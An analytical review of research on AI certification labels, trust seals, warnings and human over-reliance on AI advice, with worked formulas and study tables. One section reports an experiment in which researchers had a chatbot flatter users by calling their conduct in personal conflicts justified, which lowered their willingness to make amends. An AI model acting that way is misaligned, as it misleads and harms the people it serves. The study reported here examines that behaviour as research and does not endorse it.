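*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) used a preregistered online experiment to test whether labels change trust, which focus groups can't establish. Seals generally didn't change how much participants trusted an AI system, but trust did rise if they trusted the institution that issued the seal.

This fits the idea that people who trust the issuer come to trust the product. But people who trust institutions may be more likely to believe reassurances of any kind. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by showing randomly assigned groups the same seal under the names of different issuers.

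*Explained or Certified?*, a summary of the research by the consultancy OwnYourAI, reports that a seal also had no effect on trust in a second experiment with 436 participants, although explanations of the AI improved their understanding of it.

By contrast, *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports clear effects in three experiments. In the first two, participants imagined applying to a company whose AI system, MyJob, would decide whether to invite them to an interview. Some also saw a certification label and an explanation of what it meant. In the third, some participants rated two systems that decided on job interviews and university places, and others rated two that recommended music and television series. In half of the groups one of the two systems had a label, and in the other half neither did.

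Participants rated statements on seven-point scales. Some statements measured trust in the system's competence ("MyJob is competent") and others trust in its goodwill and integrity ("MyJob cares about my well-being"). The short label was a simple mark, and the long one added seven requirements for trustworthy AI from the European Commission's expert group. The table shows how average ratings differed between groups.

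| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Trust in competence | Trust in goodwill | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 128 | Short label or none | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| Second | 232 | Short label or none | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| Second | 232 | Long label or none | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| Third | 846 | Long label or none | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |
| Third | 846 | Unlabelled system, when the other system had a label or didn't | −0.29 | −0.13 | −0.29 |

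All of these differences are statistically significant except the −0.13.

The second experiment used the same scenario and short label as the first, and the researchers again recruited people through social media and direct messages. Yet the effects were about twice as large, a difference too big to be due to chance, and the paper doesn't explain it. Participants in both experiments were 28 on average and mostly lived in Germany.

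The third experiment is a better guide to the size of the effect because it had far more participants, and they resembled the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. The label raised the average intention to use the system from 3.40 to 4.04, where 4 is the middle of the scale. On average, people leaned slightly against using the system when it had no label and were neutral when it had one. The effect was about the same for job applications as for music. The Swiss respondents surveyed by Scharowski and colleagues, however, had gained more trust where the stakes were high.

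In the second experiment, the long label raised trust in competence by 0.55 points more than the short one, and trust in goodwill by 0.41 points more. De Almeida and colleagues think this challenges earlier advice against putting much information on a label. But the seven listed requirements would be the same for every certified system, so participants learned more from them about the certificate but nothing more about how well MyJob itself worked.

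The researchers also conclude that the label made people more willing to use the AI because it made them trust it more. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for the label's overall effect. They assigned the label at random, but they measured trust without manipulating it, and did so in the same questionnaire as intention to use. In the second experiment, answers about trust and intention to use were very strongly correlated, so participants may hardly have distinguished between the two.

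The last row of the table shows that when one system had a label, people were less willing to use the other one. This loss was nearly half as large as the labelled system's gain. A small firm with a sound product could therefore lose customers because a competitor paid for an audit. Pfeuffer found that people treat unlabelled products as average, but this is less reassuring for such firms than it sounds, because in her first experiment people rated those products before they had seen any labels and so had nothing to compare them with.

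### Why the results differ

In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, every unlabelled system came with a statement that it had not received a certification label. Real products don't carry such a statement. If it lowered the ratings of unlabelled systems, the label would look more effective than it is. This could explain only part of the label's measured effect, because the first two experiments found larger effects and their descriptions mention no such statement.

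The type of decision is a less likely explanation, since the label worked about equally well for hiring and for music. What else people know about the system may matter more. Participants in *Beyond Black Boxes* had read only a short description of an imaginary program, so they had little besides the label to judge it by. The experiment with 436 people also tested explanations of the AI, which give users another basis for their judgement.

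The wording that accompanies a label probably matters a good deal. In the third experiment, participants who saw the label also read that a panel of experts had verified the system against criteria from the European Commission's expert group. Anyone who believed this had good reason to trust the system more, with or without a logo. The experiment therefore tested the logo and the endorsement together, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't check whether participants had registered the label as intended. On a real website, many users will see only the logo. They may not know what it means, since Wischnewski and colleagues found that people most wanted verification from a seal but understood verification seals least.

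The issuer may be the best explanation, because it fits both sets of results. The label in the third experiment came from an unnamed "foundation specialized in assessing AI trustworthiness". Participants couldn't have had a bad experience with this foundation or read that it depended on fees from the companies it certified. If a seal works only on people who trust its issuer, a seal from an issuer with no known faults should have a large average effect, and a seal from an issuer that people doubt should have hardly any effect. De Almeida and colleagues don't report how far participants trusted the foundation, so this explanation is still a guess.

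A label may not change some people's trust, whoever issues it. In Fischer and colleagues' interviews, most comments about trust in labels were positive, and one interviewee said a label would help because professionals had approved the system. But the researchers also counted 20 remarks sceptical of AI in general and eight sceptical of regulation.

### Who people want as the certifier

In *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, Blösser and Weihrauch (2024) asked 404 people in Britain about four possible certifiers: the government, a non-governmental organisation (NGO), a commercial auditor and the company itself. Each participant considered only one certifier and rated from 1 to 7 how far they would approve of it certifying eight uses of AI, including allocating social housing, reading medical scans, deciding where to send police and pricing insurance. All participants read that the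 certifier would test the AI against the same international standards, so the ratings should mainly reflect who did the checking.

The government scored 4.79, the NGO 4.47, the commercial auditor 4.19 and the company itself 4.17. The government's lead over the auditor and the company was statistically significant, but the NGO's score didn't differ significantly from any of the others. The preference for government was clear in health and public safety but not in finance or social benefits. Blösser and Weihrauch chose Britain because trust in government was particularly low there, so the lead may be larger in other countries.

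People approved of a commercial auditor no more than they approved of a company that certified itself. This is awkward for the Digital Trust Label, which a commercial auditor now owns. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that some participants may not have understood the difference and imagined that a company certifying itself would have something like an internal ethics board. Others may have thought that an auditor would want to please the clients who pay it.

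However, the differences are modest, and even self-certification scored slightly above the middle of the scale. The preference for the government was much stronger in the Swiss survey, but that survey asked who should award the label, and people can have a clear favourite while still finding the alternatives acceptable.

OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises 2026 research based on interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. Both groups preferred independent organisations and government agencies as certifiers, and only one lay user supported a private company. Lay users were more positive about certification overall and took a certificate as a clear sign that they could trust the system, but for the experts that depended on how rigorous the certification process was.

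Some participants in the British focus groups thought the government had an obvious role in certifying AI, while others doubted that it was competent to do so. The participants did agree that the certifier should have expertise in AI and shouldn't profit from developing it.

### What people take a certificate to mean

The focus groups understood "certified" to mean that an official body had checked a product against set criteria and approved it. They liked that this would save them from doing their own research.

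Thinks Insight & Strategy also tested specialist terms. Participants found "safety testing" and "validation" very reassuring. "Performance testing" reassured them less because it sounded like something a company does to improve its product for its own benefit. "Bias audit" reassured hardly anyone, and most participants struggled to see how software could treat people unfairly. They also wondered who the "trusted third party" was.

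The most reassuring terms aren't necessarily the most informative. Users would learn more from test results showing how often a symptom checker misses emergencies than from the word "validated", but the word might well increase their trust more.

Participants were also wary of certificates for whole companies. They assumed that a "certified AI company" would be checking its own products, and they preferred a certified product or one made by a certified professional. The same assumption could reduce trust in ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, although outside auditors can award them.

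People may also expect a certificate to be more up to date than it is. According to OwnYourAI, lay users in the 2026 interviews wanted a check every year, and experts wanted one whenever the system changed. The Digital Trust Label apparently has no check in its first two years. Know Center (2026) calls its seal "visible evidence of trustworthy AI", but the required assessment takes place during a research or prototype phase, and few customers would guess that the assessors may have examined a prototype.

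The experts interviewed suggested preventing certificate fraud with technical safeguards, such as cryptographic methods, while the lay users relied more on strict laws and penalties.

### Whether more trust is an improvement

A label can raise users' trust without helping them. Suppose trust averages 4.5 on a seven-point scale for a good symptom checker and 3.5 for a bad one. If a label adds 0.8 to each, the averages become 5.3 and 4.3. The gap is still one point, so users are more willing to use both but no better at telling them apart.

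De Almeida and colleagues describe the challenge as matching users' trust to a system's actual trustworthiness. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) also focuses on whether people assess trustworthiness accurately. But the experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* couldn't test this, because MyJob doesn't exist and so has no actual trustworthiness to compare with people's trust. Pfeuffer deliberately used imaginary products to study how trustworthy a product seems separately from how trustworthy it is.

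Participants don't seem to have drawn careful conclusions from the label. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, the label raised trust in the system's goodwill at least as much as trust in its competence. An audit can establish that hiring software is accurate, but it can't make the software care about an applicant's well-being. The label seems to have improved people's general impression of the system, including qualities the certificate couldn't cover.

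Raising trust across the board can still do some good. De Almeida and colleagues start from the view that distrust prevents AI from reaching its potential. If most labelled systems are sound, people may benefit from using them more, even if the label hasn't taught them to tell good from bad. How many need to be sound depends on what is at stake. Let s be the share of labelled systems that are sound, G the average gain from using a sound one and L the average loss from using an unsound one. If the label increases the use of both kinds equally, users benefit on average only if

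s × G > (1 − s) × L, or s > L/(G + L)

A bad music recommender may harm users about as much as a good one helps them, in which case just over half of the labelled systems would have to be sound for the label to justify trust. If a good symptom checker saves each user £20 worth of time on average and a bad one does £180 worth of harm, more than 90% would have to be sound. The label in the third experiment raised trust about equally in low-stakes and high-stakes situations, although it would need to be far more selective to justify that increase when the stakes are high. Nobody appears to have measured what share of the systems carrying any existing AI label are sound.

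A label that also lowered trust in bad systems, as Pfeuffer's graded labels did, would be more useful, but few companies would volunteer to display a poor rating.

Users may also correct their own mistakes after trying a bad system. OwnYourAI's summary of another study reports that certified systems lose more trust than uncertified ones when they perform poorly. But users first have to notice that something is wrong, which is difficult when a chatbot gives plausible but false advice or quietly passes on their data.

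## Whether labels reduce misplaced reliance

A label that raises trust in a symptom checker helps people only if they follow more of its good advice without following more of its bad advice. Most experiments on labels can't show whether that happens. Scharowski and colleagues found that a label raised trust, and Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals generally didn't, but neither tested what people did with right and wrong answers.

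### Two measures of reliance

To measure misplaced reliance, researchers need to know what a person would have answered alone. Someone whose final answer matches wrong advice may have abandoned a right answer, or she may have made the same mistake herself. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer a question, see the AI's advice and then answer again. They leave out cases in which the first answer already matched the advice, because those don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. From the remaining cases they calculate two shares:

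relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to correct advice / all cases in which the person was wrong and the advice correct

relative self-reliance = right answers kept despite wrong advice / all cases in which the person was right and the advice wrong

Both range from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on both. Under-reliance lowers the first and over-reliance lowers the second.

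Suppose people try a symptom checker on a set of cases. In eight cases their first answer is wrong and the checker's is right, and in four the reverse is true.

| | Switched to correct advice | Resisted wrong advice | Mistakes in the 12 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a label | 6 of 8 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 5 |
| With a label | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 5 |

In this example, the label makes people accept one more piece of correct advice and one more piece of wrong advice, so they make as many mistakes as before. A researcher who counted only the correct advice people accepted would still report an improvement. The new mistake could also be more dangerous than the one it replaced.

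Whether a general increase in acceptance makes people more accurate depends on whether the AI is better than they are. Let a be the AI's accuracy and h the accuracy of people on their own. Suppose a label makes people d percentage points more likely to switch to the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. They gain right answers where only the AI was right and lose them where only they were right. The share of cases in which only the AI is right, minus the share in which only the person is right, always equals a − h. So the label changes their accuracy by

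d × (a − h)

If the AI is right 80% of the time and the user is right 70% of the time, a label that raises acceptance of the AI's answers by 10 percentage points raises overall accuracy by only one point. If the user is more accurate than the AI, the same label lowers overall accuracy.

A user who could always tell which of the two was right would gain far more. If the AI's mistakes were unrelated to the user's, both would be wrong in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of cases, so this user could be right in the other 94%. A trust label can't help much with this because it is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. It can help people choose a better product, but after that it can only change how readily they accept the product's answers or how carefully they check them.

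Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were fake. The researchers picked the reviews so that the AI judged half of them correctly. People switched to correct advice 30% of the time and resisted wrong advice 72% of the time. Another group, who also saw which words had influenced the AI, switched to correct advice 39% of the time and resisted wrong advice 69% of the time. The increase in switching was just about statistically significant, but the drop in resistance could easily be chance. Average trust was almost the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

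Other experiments have found the same trade-off as in the symptom-checker example. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people shown explanations with examples switched to correct advice more often than people shown only which features mattered. But they resisted wrong advice less often than people who got no explanation.

An overall score for appropriate reliance can rise without clear evidence that people are better at rejecting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that plain-language explanations improved appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper cautions against taking the higher score as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice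 from incorrect advice.

### How closely reliance follows trust

Experiments on trust would be enough to predict how a label affects reliance if reliance always rose with trust. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this connection with 60 laypeople, who answered school science questions, and 20 doctors, who diagnosed invented patients. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI system. On each one, they answered, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and answered again. They then learnt the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

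Doctors over-relied on the AI most when their trust in it was high, and under-relied on it most when their trust was low. Where their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. The doctors were right 74% of the time on their own and the AI was right 71% of the time, so by the formula above, accepting its diagnoses more often in general would have made the doctors slightly less accurate.

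A label that raised trust might well have the same two effects, but the experiment can't prove this because Srinivasan and Thomason measured trust without manipulating it. Trust rose and fell with the AI's recent performance, and the doctors who rated the AI highly may also have been the least sure of their own diagnoses. The group of doctors was also small, with only twenty people. Across the study's three groups, trust and over-reliance had correlations of 0.50 to 0.78, but those figures compare averages for each level of trust, and averages usually correlate more strongly than single decisions do.

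Trust and reliance seem less closely linked when researchers compare individuals. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher trust scores followed the AI's advice more often, but trust explained only about 18% of the variation. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to trust the system less. One of them said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

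People can also rely more on the source they trust less. In the interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students rated human experts above AI for knowledge but were more inclined to use the AI, apparently because asking a person has social drawbacks. Checking an answer doesn't always indicate distrust, either. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that chatbot users can quickly compare an answer with another source, which is often impossible for people who use AI advice in other settings. They may check out of habit even when they trust the chatbot.

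The gains in trust from labels are therefore a reason to expect some increase in over-reliance, but they don't show how large it would be. A label might even affect reliance without affecting trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) raises the possibility that a mathematical check of software that gives investment advice could be decisive for how people invest without affecting their trust.

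### The closest test of certification

A 2026 experiment by Wischnewski and others comes closest to testing how a label affects reliance. According to the summary in OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, 644 online participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. The system was either certified or uncertified, and either reliable or unreliable.

| | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
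| Trust before use | 3.53 | 3.19 |
| Vigilance before use | 3.67 | 3.87 |

Before people used the system, certification raised their trust by about 11% and lowered their vigilance (how much they were on their guard) by about 5%. Once they had used it, certification no longer directly affected either, and the system's reliability mattered most. Certification still affected trust indirectly, because people expected more of a certified system and so were more disappointed when it was unreliable, which lowered their trust.

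Certification also led people to follow correct advice more often, especially when the advice came from the unreliable system. Following correct advice is the first of Schemmer and colleagues' two measures. OwnYourAI concludes that certification can support appropriate reliance, but it doesn't report the size of the gain or any result for the second measure, resistance to wrong advice.

Without the second measure, the conclusion doesn't follow. The label in the symptom-checker example also led people to follow correct advice more often, yet they made just as many mistakes. People's lower vigilance before use suggests that something similar could have happened here, but they may have become more careful with a certified system after it disappointed them. Certification improved people's decisions if they resisted wrong advice as often as before, but it may have made those decisions worse if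 they resisted it less, because an unreliable system could easily be less accurate than its users.

Certification may have helped mainly with the unreliable system because people already followed the reliable one. Someone who sees a system make several mistakes may start to ignore it if it is uncertified, but may keep considering its advice if it has a certificate. They would then accept some correct answers they would otherwise have ignored, but few people would want a label that keeps users listening to a faulty product.

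The effect on trust faded, which is more encouraging because it suggests that people correct a false first impression. But with a chatbot, the initial effect could last much longer because users often can't tell whether an answer was right.

### Warnings, disclosed limits and sceptical instructions

If approval marks make people less careful, warnings might make them more careful. The Digital Trust Label partly depends on this, because criteria 34 and 41 require notices about a service's use of AI and its limits and risks.

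#### Warnings about sycophancy

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested notices of this kind on 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Earlier experiments had found that this makes people less willing to make amends. Three groups each saw a different notice in a banner above the chat, and a fourth group saw no banner. The table gives the difference between each group with a banner and the group without one, in standard deviations.

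| Banner | Trust in the chatbot's morals | Seeing the chatbot as objective | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This chatbot is AI, not human" | Under 0.08 either way | Under 0.08 either way | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| The chatbot may agree with you even when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, plus a statement that this harms relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

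The plain notice that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any measure. Ibrahim and colleagues note that recent legislative proposals focus on notices like this, and criterion 41 also requires one. The two stronger warnings significantly lowered trust and perceived objectivity, and made people less inclined to use the chatbot again, but these effects were small. A random person from the group with the −0.18 effect on trust would be less trusting than a random person from the group without a banner about 55% of the time.

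None of the differences in the last two columns is statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot but don't reliably reduce its influence. The study is good evidence against a large protective effect but weaker evidence that there is no effect at all. For the strongest warning, the confidence interval for feeling in the right runs from −0.20 to +0.02, which includes reductions larger than 0.15, the smallest effect the researchers had considered worth detecting. The estimate of −0.09 is also nearly as large as the −0.11 for objectivity, which was statistically significant. So the contrast between perception and influence may be less sharp than the paper's title suggests.

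Even so, the conditions favoured the warning, because it stayed on the screen throughout and was true of every conversation. Criterion 41 might produce only a line in a provider's list of risks, and that would probably have less effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons for the warnings' weak effect. The warnings didn't make people feel any less understood or cared for, and sycophancy may influence people through those feelings. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters users in general but assume it is being honest with them personally. The researchers think changing the chatbot would help more, for example by having it ask about the conflict before it takes a side.

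#### Telling people to be sceptical

A warning can also make people reject good advice. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) describes four experiments with 131 people in total. Participants sorted abstract shapes into two types or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, first alone and in a later session with advice they believed came from an AI system. All participants heard that the AI was very good but could make errors. One group also heard that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it, and that human intuition was a useful guide to its errors. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first. Its accuracy then fell steadily to 45% before recovering.

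The researchers measured performance with d′, a statistic for how well someone tells two categories apart. It is 0 for a person who guesses. A d′ of 2 means about 84% correct answers if the person doesn't favour either category. The table shows how much d′ changed between the first session and the second.

| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | +0.89 | +0.85 |
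| Correct advice | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| Wrong advice | −0.68 | −0.64 |

Correct advice helped the sceptical group less, by a margin too large to put down to chance. Wrong advice may have harmed them slightly less, but that difference could be due to chance. The paper describes the overall result as no change, with a small tendency to worsen performance. Only one of the four experiments showed a benefit from the sceptical instruction.

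Participants' trust fell and their distrust rose as the advice got worse, so they noticed the change. But when the advice returned to its original quality, they did no better than they had before the decline. Knowing that the system made mistakes apparently didn't help them spot later ones.

It can be hard to lower people's expectations of AI. FCAI, a Finnish AI research centre, describes an experiment from Aalto University in *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*. People did better at a simple letter-recognition task when they thought an AI was helping, even when the researchers had told them it was unreliable and wouldn't help.

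#### Disclaimers that stay on the screen

The sceptical instruction appeared only before the task, and a permanent reminder might work better. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested one with 400 people, who answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated numbers from pictures. It also tested highlighting words the AI was uncertain about, and giving advice that implied the answer without stating it. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), all three methods reduced over-reliance in at least some settings but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. In some groups, people became more confident after wrongly relying on the AI or wrongly ignoring it.

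In the reverse of the symptom-checker example, a disclaimer can reduce over-reliance just by making people accept less advice, including good advice. That may be worthwhile where wrong advice is much more dangerous than missing good advice, as with medicines. For a music recommender, it would mostly make people miss good suggestions.

#### Showing people a model's limits

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, gave people more specific information. They showed 15 of an AI system's predictions about whether a skin mark was cancerous to 418 people in Britain. Beforehand, some participants saw examples of good or bad predictions. One group also saw that slightly rotating or blurring a picture could change the prediction a lot.

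The researchers compared people's trust with how accurate the predictions were. Only the information about limits had a reliable effect, and it affected ratings of single predictions but not trust in the system as a whole. Trust didn't become more accurate over the 15 cases. The researchers didn't ask participants to accept or reject any prediction, so the study didn't measure reliance.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the information they read beforehand. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how far trust in single predictions was from actual performance, and the introductory information added only about 3%. But part of the 31% probably comes from the method, because performance differed between the sets, so two people who gave identical ratings could be close to the right level with one set and far from it with another. In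 the trust ratings themselves, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction another 5.4%. Participants also never learnt which predictions were right, so they had little chance to adjust their trust.

A notice under criterion 34 would be much like this study's notice about limits, so the result gives some hope that users would consider such a notice when judging single answers. The result doesn't show that they would catch more mistakes.

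#### Teaching people about AI

Short lessons on AI have had mixed results. Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. Managing use well isn't quite the same as rejecting wrong answers, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. A label is unlikely to teach people more than a lesson does.

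### Measures that do more than a general warning

People make better decisions when they learn how accurate a particular AI system is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying, with advice from an AI system. When the system was poor and nobody told them, they did worse than they would have alone, but their performance recovered when they learnt how accurate it was. People with a good system did better whether or not they knew its quality.

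So nearly all the benefit came from exposing the poor system, much as accuracy scores helped people avoid "lemons" in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues. A voluntary, pass-only label can't expose poor systems this way, so a compulsory accuracy figure would be much better for that.

Srinivasan and Thomason tested measures that vary from one answer to the next. When a user's trust rose above 8 out of 10, the AI added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. This cut over-reliance at those times by 10% to 23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8% to 20%. Giving such reasons with every answer worked less well, and in one of the three settings, people with high trust then did worse than those who never saw any. A forced ten-second pause before the final answer also reduced over-reliance when trust was high.

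A provider couldn't copy this directly. Participants rated their trust after every problem, which few people would do for a real chatbot, and the researchers couldn't reliably infer trust from behaviour alone. A simpler version would give the extra reasons based on the subject, always for questions about medicines but not for questions about recipes. The researchers didn't test that version.

Showing sources may help too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites research in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while source citations were associated with less over-reliance. Citations give the user something to check, but they don't help if the source doesn't exist or nobody opens it.

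A trust label could require features like these. Criterion 38 bans designs that invite over-reliance, but it doesn't require any that reduce it. A new criterion could require health chatbots to link to real sources and give reasons for doubt on high-risk questions. An auditor could check this by using the product, and users would benefit even if they never noticed the label. This seems a more promising way to reduce misplaced reliance than changing what people think when they see the logo.

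### Questions without a right answer

The two measures of reliance only work if someone knows the right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to trying to match trust to trustworthiness in every decision. They describe a hiker at a fork in the trail, with a storm approaching, who asks an AI system which path to take. It correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and is injured. By the usual standard, the hiker relied on the AI appropriately because the advice about distance was right, but distance may have been the wrong thing to ask about.

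Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, in which the options and possible outcomes are known, from large-world problems, in which some of them can't be known. Judging whether a skin mark is cancerous is close to a small-world problem, while deciding whether to leave one's job is a large-world problem. Matching trust to accuracy makes sense for the skin mark, but for the job there may be no correct answer to compare the advice with. The AI may also change what the user wants, which would change the standard for judging its advice.

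They add that following advice is only one way to deal with uncertainty. The hiker could also wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone with more experience. A study that only lets people accept or reject an answer leaves out these options. A label does too, because it can only help people decide whether to delegate to a particular product.

The two measures are still useful, although the objection limits what they can show. Benk and Sokol accept that the measures suit well-defined problems, and many products that might carry a label do one well-defined job, such as checking symptoms or estimating travel times. The objection is stronger for general-purpose chatbots, which people also ask about their relationships and careers. Ibrahim and colleagues faced this difficulty in their study of warnings, so they measured how much the chatbot influenced people rather than whether they reached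 the right view.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on an AI when they learnt about the values it might have. A suggested sentence is rarely right or wrong, so whether relying less is an improvement depends on what the writer wanted.

Benk and Sokol would judge a decision partly by how the person reached it, for example by whether they considered their aims and the alternatives. They admit this is hard, because people tend to judge decisions by their results. An auditor could still check something related, such as whether a chatbot asks what the user wants before it recommends anything.

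### What remains untested

Nobody appears to have measured whether the Digital Trust Label, or any other AI label in use, changes how often people follow an AI's right and wrong answers. People may have seen a real label many times, so its effect could be weaker or stronger than in an experiment.

Experiments also tend to use AI that makes many more mistakes than a good product does. Schemmer and colleagues made theirs wrong half the time. Frequent mistakes make a study more practical, because fewer decisions are needed. Suppose a label lowered people's resistance to wrong advice from 70% to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 1,400 cases in each group in which the user was right and the advice wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time and users 70%, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of decisions would be such cases. Each group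 would then have to make about 20,000 decisions, and more if the same people made many of them. Over-reliance on a good product is therefore hard to measure, although with millions of users it could still do a lot of harm.

Studies of real use suggest that over-reliance isn't always the main problem. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed conversations that students had with ChatGPT while answering quiz questions. In 46 of about 315 attempts, the student ignored a correct suggestion and got the answer wrong, while in 13 the student followed an incorrect one. A label that made these students accept more advice might have helped them. But the counts don't show that the students were good at spotting errors, because ChatGPT may have given them few wrong suggestions.

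The effects of long-term use are the least understood. *Certified But Imperfect* compared people before and after they used a system, but not over months of ordinary use. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged whether news was true or false with and without an AI system's help over four weeks. They did much better with the AI, but their unassisted accuracy right after using it declined steadily. Tiredness or short-term dependence may explain part of the decline, and the study didn't involve a label.

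If a label led people to use AI more, and their own judgement got worse as a result, the two standard measures could miss the harm. They cover only what people do when their first answer differs from the AI's. Someone whose judgement had got worse would give more wrong first answers, then switch to the AI's correct ones and score well on the first measure. To detect this harm, researchers would have to run a trial of the label for months and regularly test people without the AI.
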